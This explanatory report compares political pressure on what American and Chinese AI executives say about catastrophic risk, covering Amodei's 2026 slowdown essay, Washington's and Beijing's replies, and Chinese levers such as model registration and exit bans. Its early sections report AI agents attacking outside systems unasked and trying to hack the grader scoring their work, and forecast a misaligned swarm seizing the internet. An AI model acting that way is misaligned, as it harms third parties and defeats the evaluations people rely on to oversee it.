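# Political pressure on what AI executives say about catastrophic risk in China and the United States

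## What counts as political pressure on executives' speech?

A few companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Several of their leaders have said in public that the technology could cause mass death, escape human control or end humanity. Executives who make such statements, called catastrophic-risk talk here, may face political consequences in both countries. In China these come from the Party-state, the single system of power formed by the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. In the United States they come mostly from the president, his advisers and federal agencies, though investors and rivals also apply pressure.

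People who ask whether China and the United States now discourage the same talk often mean different things by "pressure". A president who calls a warning a hoax and a border officer who stops an executive from leaving the country may both be reacting to something the executive said, but using one word for both without explanation would be odd.

### What the executives say, and why people listen

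Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the clearest recent example of an executive warning about catastrophic risk on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" scoring their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful.

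This is a warning about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Amodei has also written about mass death. In January he described a danger with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He voices worries about unemployment just as often, but they fall outside the definition.

Warnings usually come with a policy proposal, which can make it hard to tell what a critic is attacking. The September essay asked leading labs to slow down, and this report refers to the essay and the support it drew from rivals as the September 2026 slowdown call. A politician who attacks the call may be attacking the prediction, the proposed slowdown or the man who wrote the essay, and often attacks all three in one post.

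Many academics have made similar predictions, but a chief executive's carry extra weight, partly because he has seen things that outsiders have not. Amodei could report that AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI inside Anthropic, and that the company had had its own incidents, less severe than OpenAI's. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the big AI firms. Outsiders can repeat that claim, but they have to rely on someone else's account.

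An executive who warns about AI's dangers also has a financial stake in how people respond. On one view this makes the warning more believable, because it may frighten customers and invite regulation. Critics think it makes the warning less believable. Some accuse executives of fear-mongering, or exaggerating AI's dangers for gain. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself and burden its competitors. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya as saying that Amodei was arguing to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted public favor and a hand in setting their own safety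 rules. Both companies were also seeking new capital before selling shares to the public.

Amodei complained in the September essay that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype, regulatory capture and "doomerism", a hostile label for the belief that AI is likely to end in catastrophe. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said the company had repeatedly given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Neither the accusations nor his reply settles whether the warnings are true, since a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct.

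Officials also have a practical reason to care what AI executives say, because executives have a route into policymaking that most speakers lack. On the day of the September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. Eleven days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. By November, Amodei was setting out principles for legislation and could point to a White House accord that recommended steps similar to ones he had proposed.

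### The speakers

On the American side, Amodei is still Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founder Jack Clark is another of its public voices. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI. He endorsed the September essay with the words "Dario is right", and Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. Demis Hassabis is still often described as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he gave up that title in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations.

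The Chinese speakers are less familiar abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025 for its cheap and capable models. Eric Xu has been one of several executives who take turns as chairman of Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company. Zhang Peng has led Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Eddie Wu became chief executive of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models, in 2023.

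### Rebuttal, threat, penalty, market pressure and silence

Political pressure is harm that officials or political actors inflict or threaten because of what someone says. The mildest sort is rebuttal. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump wrote on his Truth Social network, "I am the Hoax Buster", and called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world one more hoax, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. This is unpleasant for the executives and may lose them allies, but Basu reported no penalty or threat of one.

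Officials can also apply pressure through informal threats. The best-documented example comes from outside AI, in the Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. According to the complaint by the National Rifle Association (NRA), she met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018, told them she wanted to weaken the NRA, and listed technical violations in the insurance market. The complaint says she then told them her agency would be less interested in the violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She issued no order. Lawyers call such informal pressure from officials jawboning, though the word also covers honest persuasion.

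Formal penalties leave written records. Vullo's agency later settled with the insurers over breaches of state insurance law. Lockton agreed to pay $7 million, Lloyd's $5 million and Chubb $1.3 million, and all three promised to stop providing NRA-endorsed programs, even lawful ones. Formal penalties in China include exit bans, which are orders that stop someone from leaving the country, although these restrict the person rather than fine the company.

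It is hard to tell whether a formal measure was motivated by speech. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. On 4 June, Anthropic had published a report on AI that builds its own successors. If the department issued the order because of the company's speech, it was retaliation, which the First Amendment generally forbids, but the closeness of the dates does not show that this was the motive.

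Private commercial pressure comes from customers, investors, suppliers and business partners. After a gunman killed 17 students and staff at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the insurer MetLife ended a discount program it had offered with the NRA. If a company does that for its own reasons, no official has imposed anything. Lockton's decision to drop the NRA in the same weeks looked much the same from outside, but its chairman said privately that the firm feared losing its license. AI labs face a version of commercial pressure through the stock market, where investors react quickly to news about the people in charge. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news of Hassabis's move.

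Executives self-censor when they hold back a statement for fear of its consequences. For example, a chief executive might cut the paragraph on loss of control from a speech, though nobody asked her to, because a regulator will rule on her company's license next week. If many executives do the same, the resulting fall in lawful speech is called a chilling effect. Any of the pressures above can lead to self-censorship, including a rebuttal, if the person who hears it expects worse to follow.

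### Why a rebuttal is not by itself suppression

Voters choose officials partly for their opinions. If Trump believes that talk of an AI takeover is nonsense, he is entitled to say so, and people who think the warnings are exaggerated will want him to. If every official reply counted as suppression, executives could lobby the public on AI policy while the officials responsible for that policy had to keep quiet. Alex Abdo, litigation director of the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, welcomed the *Vullo* decision because it bars the government from coercion but still lets it speak out forcefully, which he considers necessary for governing effectively.

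The US Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may criticize a belief as forcefully as she likes in the hope of persuading people, but may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress it. To tell persuasion from coercion, American courts consider the official's words and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. On authority, the Court observed that a group in New York would react differently to a stern letter from the local federal prosecutor than to the same letter from an out-of-state school board.

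Trump's posts come out on the side of rebuttal by this test, though not comfortably. The tone was hostile, and no American official has more authority over an AI company than the president. What the posts lacked was a consequence. Nor did they silence their main target, since Amodei published a sequel two months later with more detailed demands than the original. (One stubborn executive proves little about the others.)

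Whether an official's statement is a threat can depend on its context. In *Vullo*, the lower court found the agency's public letters even-handed and unthreatening, but the Supreme Court faulted it for judging them apart from the private meeting with Lloyd's. A threat also need not be explicit. An executive whose company received a damaging government order in June may take a presidential insult in September as a reminder of that order, while a rival with no such history would take it only as an insult. This report therefore counts a rebuttal as the weakest kind of political pressure until there is evidence that the same officials have tied a penalty to the speech.

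### Questions for comparing the two countries

The line between persuasion and coercion comes from American law, and a comparison that asked only whether China respects the First Amendment would be short and useless. These questions can be put to either country:

- **Who applies the pressure?** A head of state, a regulator, a party office and a shareholder have very different powers over a company.
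- **On what legal basis?** A valid one does not settle the matter. The New York insurers really had broken the law, and the justices still held that Vullo could not enforce it in order to punish speech.
- **With what penalty?** This runs from ridicule through lost business and fines to the loss of personal liberty. It matters a good deal whether the cost lands on the firm or on the individual.
- **How likely is it?** A terrible penalty that officials almost never use may deter less than a modest one that they use every time.
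- **How predictable is it?** Speakers who cannot tell where the limit lies tend to stay well inside it.
- **What remedy exists?** The NRA could sue, but six years passed between the Lloyd's meeting and the Supreme Court's ruling. Even then the ruling only let the claim go forward, and Vullo could still plead official immunity. Chinese courts do not hear constitutional free-speech claims of this kind at all.

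The answers will not add up to a score. A political system could apply mild pressure unpredictably, or harsh pressure with completely clear rules about what it forbids, and an executive could sensibly decline to comment under either.

### What silence can and cannot show

An executive who never mentions catastrophic risk may be afraid of political consequences, think the idea is far-fetched, or not want to alarm customers. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart, and one person can have all three.

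An executive's restraint can be mistaken for self-censorship. People had floated a pause in AI development since 2023, but Amodei did not call for a slowdown until 2026. He says the idea made little sense earlier because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Commercial interest can also influence which risks companies discuss without silencing them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that the companies were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers such as AI in military technology. She complains that they talk about catastrophe because it is the more comfortable subject, which is roughly the opposite of a chilling effect.

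Showing that fear caused a silence takes evidence beyond the silence itself, such as a deleted passage, a sudden change after an official warning, a colleague's testimony, or different messages at home and abroad. The NRA's case had evidence of this quality, including the Lockton chairman's telephone call and board minutes in which Lloyd's described the gun issue as having become "a regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter". Lawsuits bring such records into the open in the United States. A Chinese company's records are much less likely to become public, so a lack of documented self-censorship there is weak evidence that executives feel free to speak.

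## How did Washington and Beijing answer the September 2026 call to slow AI?

By 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, the American president and China's Foreign Ministry had both attacked it, but they objected to different things.

### The agent incidents and a resignation

In late July, before Amodei called for a slowdown, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

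In the summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Amodei wrote that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves so that the group would succeed. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, and wanted all frontier labs to act as if it had happened to them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post nine days later, when it had 172 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested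 (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). This makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own shares.

In a second post, more relevant to political pressure, Coxon said that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting to fear in private. If he is right, executives' public warnings understate what they believe, which is the opposite of the usual accusation that they are hyping the danger. But Coxon is only one former employee, he named no one, and executives' wish to sound sensible doesn't show that they are afraid of officials.

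Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon while still working there. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe.

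### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation. Its forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet got most of the attention, but its request to the labs was more modest. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two, if the labs used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

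He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, permanently, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in this way. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
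3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The essay's third step mostly concerns China. Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but he also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quoted the passage that caused the trouble, in which Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His reasons were that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent, and that if they got past those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

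Amodei wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic had already argued in May that acting against export-control evasion and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

By Amodei's reasoning, these restrictions are partly a safety measure, because the United States can slow only by the length of its lead and a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Someone in Beijing could conclude from the same reasoning that China was being asked to stay behind so that American companies would have time to be careful.

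Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he found the "grave danger" claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He objected that Amodei never explained how a lead in models turns into military domination, since drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also accused Amodei of fearing that AI would escape control at home while assuming it would stay an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. This second objection only partly holds, because the passage mentions Chinese alignment failures before it discusses drones.

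### Support from rivals

Altman replied the same day, saying he agreed. He said in a post that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks (quoted in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, Gupta, 2026). He also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic had. Musk's three-word endorsement, which *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) sets beside Altman's promise, made no commitments for SpaceXAI.

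Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives in favor: Amodei, Altman and Musk. Murphy did not count Hassabis, who was no longer a chief executive, but Google DeepMind's head of AI safety had signed the July statement.

### The first replies in Washington

On 13 September, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", without naming any (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". This answer was looser than the posts he wrote the next day.

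Trump's concession about guardrails did not last long. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (The News International, *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’*, 2026). In his "hoax" posts the same day, he warned that efforts to slow AI could let China overtake the United States.

Other politicians in Washington were friendlier to the idea. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders, though he shared Trump's worry about China and asked people not to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the top House Democrat, approvingly cited the chief executives and called for action to slow development. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, expected officials to meet that week to discuss next steps.

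David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, made the most pointed reply. He argued that Amodei and his fellow executives set the pace themselves, so they could slow down whenever they liked. If they wanted to avoid superintelligence, the simplest course was "for you to agree not to build it". This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the race dangerous while taking part in it. The essay gives a partial answer: a lab that slows alone gives up its commercial position, and an agreement among rivals may need the government's help to be legal. But Sacks could still fairly ask why Anthropic had committed itself only to the evaluators and not to a slower pace.

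### "Fearmongering" and the Global Times

Beijing and Washington were already arguing about AI when the essay appeared. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly. Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet on 24 September, with AI on the agenda.

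The state-run newspaper Global Times published an editorial against the essay on Sunday 13 September, before the Foreign Ministry had commented. The newspaper said the essay might look like a text about global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay at his regular press conference. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI for good.

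Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the Chinese case most fully on 18 September. It acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns around AI" but denied that the American executives were acting on those concerns, and accused them of trying to keep their market dominance.

Most of their evidence came from Anthropic's business. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news broke that the company hoped to raise $100 billion in a share sale, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic had signed computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, and was paying Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said talk of a slowdown would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership". Liu Dian of Fudan University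 argued that safety tests and outside audits would cost newcomers more, relative to their size, than established leaders, and so would slow the newcomers most.

Liu's argument is the more persuasive of the two. Compliance costs often burden small firms more, whatever the motives of whoever proposes the rules. The timing is weaker evidence because Amodei had already signed the July statement, although a company preparing such a large share sale may well have been thinking about it in July too. The computing deals do not contradict the essay, which never proposed to stop training models, though a critic could reply that this shows how little Anthropic was offering to give up.

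Americans were saying much the same thing. The investigation quoted Sacks, Trump's own adviser, calling the proposal "a regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out a day earlier that Anthropic was currently winning the race it wanted to slow, and was also preparing to sell shares. Karpf, though, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. His objection was to an industry that polices itself. Global Times' reporters ended up somewhere else, with praise for China's open models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. (Downloads measure popularity, so the figure has little bearing on whether the models are safe.)

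### Which claim did Beijing reject?

"Fearmongering" could refer to either of two claims by Amodei that a government might dislike. He had said that AI could soon slip out of human control and do enormous damage, and that the world would be in danger if China took the lead.

The context suggests that Guo was mainly criticizing the claim about China. According to Global Times, the reporter's question was about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American national security. The editorial was about containment. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) also treated Guo's remark as criticism of the "dire warnings about China".

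Chinese officials were also issuing AI warnings that month. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence service, had just called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In an essay published on 13 September, a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. These officials evidently do not regard all talk of AI danger as taboo, though the dangers they warn of often come from foreigners.

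Trump's objection was nearly the opposite. He said the predicted catastrophe "won't happen", but he agreed with Amodei on the importance of staying ahead of China, and Amodei had cited Trump's Treasury secretary in support. Beijing rejected the claim about China's lead and mostly didn't challenge the prediction, though it was far from endorsing it. No official quoted in these reports said that a swarm of agents might take over the internet, and Guo's word was broad enough to apply to anyone who did.

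Beijing's complaint of hostility had some basis. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington sought it while cutting off Beijing's access to the best chips. Amodei held to his position in his November sequel, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, complained that the sequel barely mentioned international coordination, the part of the plan that offered Beijing a role.

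### Eric Xu's answer

On 17 September, reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, about the American calls for a slowdown. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) gives his answer in English. Xu said the big American developers have massive computing power, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and they may be able to perceive a type of risk that developers in China cannot. He said Chinese companies therefore "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks. He added that driving AI forward and managing its risks had to be balanced.

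Huawei published its own record of the session on 5 October, and *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarizes it. In this fuller version, Xu also said that most Chinese models are open source, so their progress is fairly transparent, unlike that of American models. He added that Chinese developers might feel the same way as the leading American companies once they had caught up. At the very least, he said, people needed to make sure that AI does good and not evil.

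Xu's recommendation to speed up in order to find out whether to slow down resembles Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from. Xu was in effect placing China at an earlier stage of the same development. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thought people at American labs may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do. But the gap may be too small to support Xu's argument, since by some measures Chinese models were already as capable as American ones. Smith had argued three days before Xu spoke that a slowdown would require China to become "properly scared", and Xu's answer suggests that China was far from that.

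Xu, like Amodei, had a commercial interest in his conclusion. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models, so faster development would bring it more customers. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough of this equipment to meet demand.

His answer also avoided everything Beijing had objected to. He did not call the American warnings false or say that China should slow down, and the balance he recommended matches the official approach, in which China deploys AI quickly while regulators write mandatory safety standards. He may have been cautious because of what the Foreign Ministry had said three days earlier. It is equally possible that he said what he believes and what suits Huawei. The public record of the session does not show which explanation is right.

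### The same accusation at home and abroad

Guo was rebuking a foreigner. The Foreign Ministry does not regulate Anthropic, and he announced no penalty for Amodei or anyone else. But Chinese executives could also hear him, and they learned which word their government would use for an alarming statement about AI. Trump was talking about companies under his own government's authority, but their executives had allies. On the Sunday Trump gave his first reply, Coxon went on NBC and ABC to urge the United States and China to slow down together, and the leader of the House Democrats quoted the chief executives to argue against the Republicans.

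Sacks and Global Times both accused Amodei of regulatory capture within days of each other. Amodei could answer both of them publicly and keep running his company. It is unclear whether a Chinese executive who had written the same essay could have done so if his own government had made that accusation.

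## What can the Party-state do to a Chinese AI executive who speaks out?

No published Chinese law forbids an executive to predict an AI catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that official but non-binding safety guidance even lists loss of control among the risks. An official who wanted to punish such a prediction would therefore have to use a power meant for another purpose. Many such powers exist, and several let officials act without giving a reason.

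### The Party inside the company

Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full Party members must form a Party organization. Company law requires the firm to provide what that organization needs for its activities. In a private company, the organization has no legal power to dismiss the chief executive or veto a speech, but it gives higher Party officials a regular way to pass on their preferences, often to someone who is also a senior manager. Outsiders almost never see these conversations, so they cannot tell how often they change what an executive says in public.

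Executives who belong to the Party can also be punished under its disciplinary rules, which since 2015 have made "improper discussion" of central policies an offense, with expulsion as the heaviest penalty. Central policy on AI is to develop it quickly and keep it safe, so a member who only predicted danger could plausibly claim to be supporting that policy. That claim would be harder to make after calling for a slowdown.

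State bodies also own small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed entity took a 1% stake in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. At a board meeting, such a director can complain about an executive's awkward interview without invoking any law.

### Registering a model

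The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls which AI models companies may offer to the Chinese public. Article 17 of its August 2023 Interim Measures requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register the model before release. To pass, a provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of Article 4.

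A 2025 technical standard gives the details, covering 31 risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, notes that violations of core socialist values come first on its list. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

All this concerns a chatbot's answers, and no public rule makes the founder's opinions part of the file. But the CAC has discretion over a step that the company can't skip, and a delay of a few months is expensive when rivals release new models all the time. A founder who said in public that his models might escape human control would also be giving the regulator a respectable reason to look at the next one more slowly. (This is an inference about how the power could work. There is no documented example.)

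The CAC can also open an investigation. In September 2026 it was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that both had routed sensitive user data to its Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, noted that the regulator was not focusing on Alibaba, although Anthropic had described a larger campaign there. There may be a good reason for the difference. Still, a regulator that can choose which companies to investigate has a lot of influence over all of them, even when the investigation is about data and not about anything an executive has said on catastrophic risk.

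### The campaign against negative emotions

The CAC also polices online speech. On 22 September 2025 it announced a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions". *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Wang, 2025) lists the campaign's four targets, including "promoting fear and anxiety" and "excessively amplifying pessimism and negativity". Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* reported that inspectors would check trending topics, recommendations and user comments on social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms.

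A warning that AI could kill millions of people promotes fear in the ordinary sense, but the officials behind the campaign seem to have had other topics in mind. Wang connects the targets with youth unemployment, quarrels between men and women, and the pressures of modern life. A list of negative topics that circulated online included parents' complaints about "unfilial children" and mockery of "bizarre bosses", according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). Neither source gives AI catastrophe as an example.

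On the campaign's first day, Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason, but Wang thinks the likely cause was his frequent talk about how hard it is for graduates to find work. The accounts came back on 22 October, again without explanation. In his first livestream afterwards, Zhang told viewers that every university major "has great potential".

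Platforms do much of the deleting themselves. Rules in force since March 2020 require them to remove illegal content, including rumors that disturb economic or social order, and to guard against a looser category of "harmful" content. Wang found that because the campaign's criteria were vague, platforms chose the safest course and throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately. A cautious junior moderator could therefore remove an executive's remarks about losing control of AI without any official having read them.

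David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, thinks these "special actions" are meant to instill fear. His list of earlier ones includes a three-month campaign in 2025 against abuses of AI such as deepfakes and cloned voices. A campaign in March 2024 protected companies and entrepreneurs from false information about them. So the regulator sometimes protects executives online, and a founder might even ask it for help against critics.

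### Money, chips and customers

State support depends less on law than on officials' preferences. In March 2025, for example, Zhipu raised 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) from investors backed by the city of Hangzhou. Local governments and state-owned companies also buy AI services. They could switch suppliers because of an executive's speech without giving that reason, and the company that lost the business would struggle to prove it.

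Chips may be the more powerful lever. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The aim was to favor domestic suppliers. But Huawei cannot meet demand for its computing equipment, as Eric Xu admitted a year later, so some companies have to wait. A lab whose founder had annoyed the government would have reason to worry about being made to wait longer, even if nobody had threatened it.

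### Permission to travel

In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

The advice later became a requirement. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said government agencies had told people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before any trip abroad. Some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces to DeepSeek. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed permission too,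 even for short trips. The sources expected the government to extend the rules to more people, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and no published rule matches what they describe. They agree that the purpose is to keep technology and talent in China. The restrictions could still affect speech, because an executive invited to discuss AI risk at a conference abroad has to ask officials for permission, and officials can refuse by citing his knowledge of chips. Because the restrictions extend to families, officials can also refuse to let relatives travel, which would matter particularly to a founder with a child at a foreign university.

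### Exit bans and detention

In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published new rules on exit bans. They took effect on 15 September, the day after the Foreign Ministry's "fearmongering" remark, but they were not a response to Amodei's essay, which appeared after they were published.

Under Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation, officials may bar a citizen from leaving China if he took part in unlawful activities abroad that endangered national security and interests. This ban lasts six months to three years from his return. Officials may also bar someone from leaving if he broke the rules on exports, technology transfer or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This second ban has no fixed term.

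The scope of the second power is disputed. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, treats it as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken export rules. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) think officials must first find a relevant violation and cannot ban someone merely because of his job or employer. The wording favors the lawyers' reading. But since 2013, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let State Council departments bar any citizen from leaving if they believe he might endanger national security or interests. That power requires no violation, and it looks like the easiest one to use against an executive who speaks out.

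HRIC (2026), a human rights group, notes that embassies and provincial governments have a role in judging what someone did abroad. A conference speech would not obviously count as unlawful, but Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned in an AFP interview that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception is likely to cover someone accused of endangering national security.

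The government imposed exit bans on two AI founders six months before these rules took effect. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the case that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving if they may face investigation.

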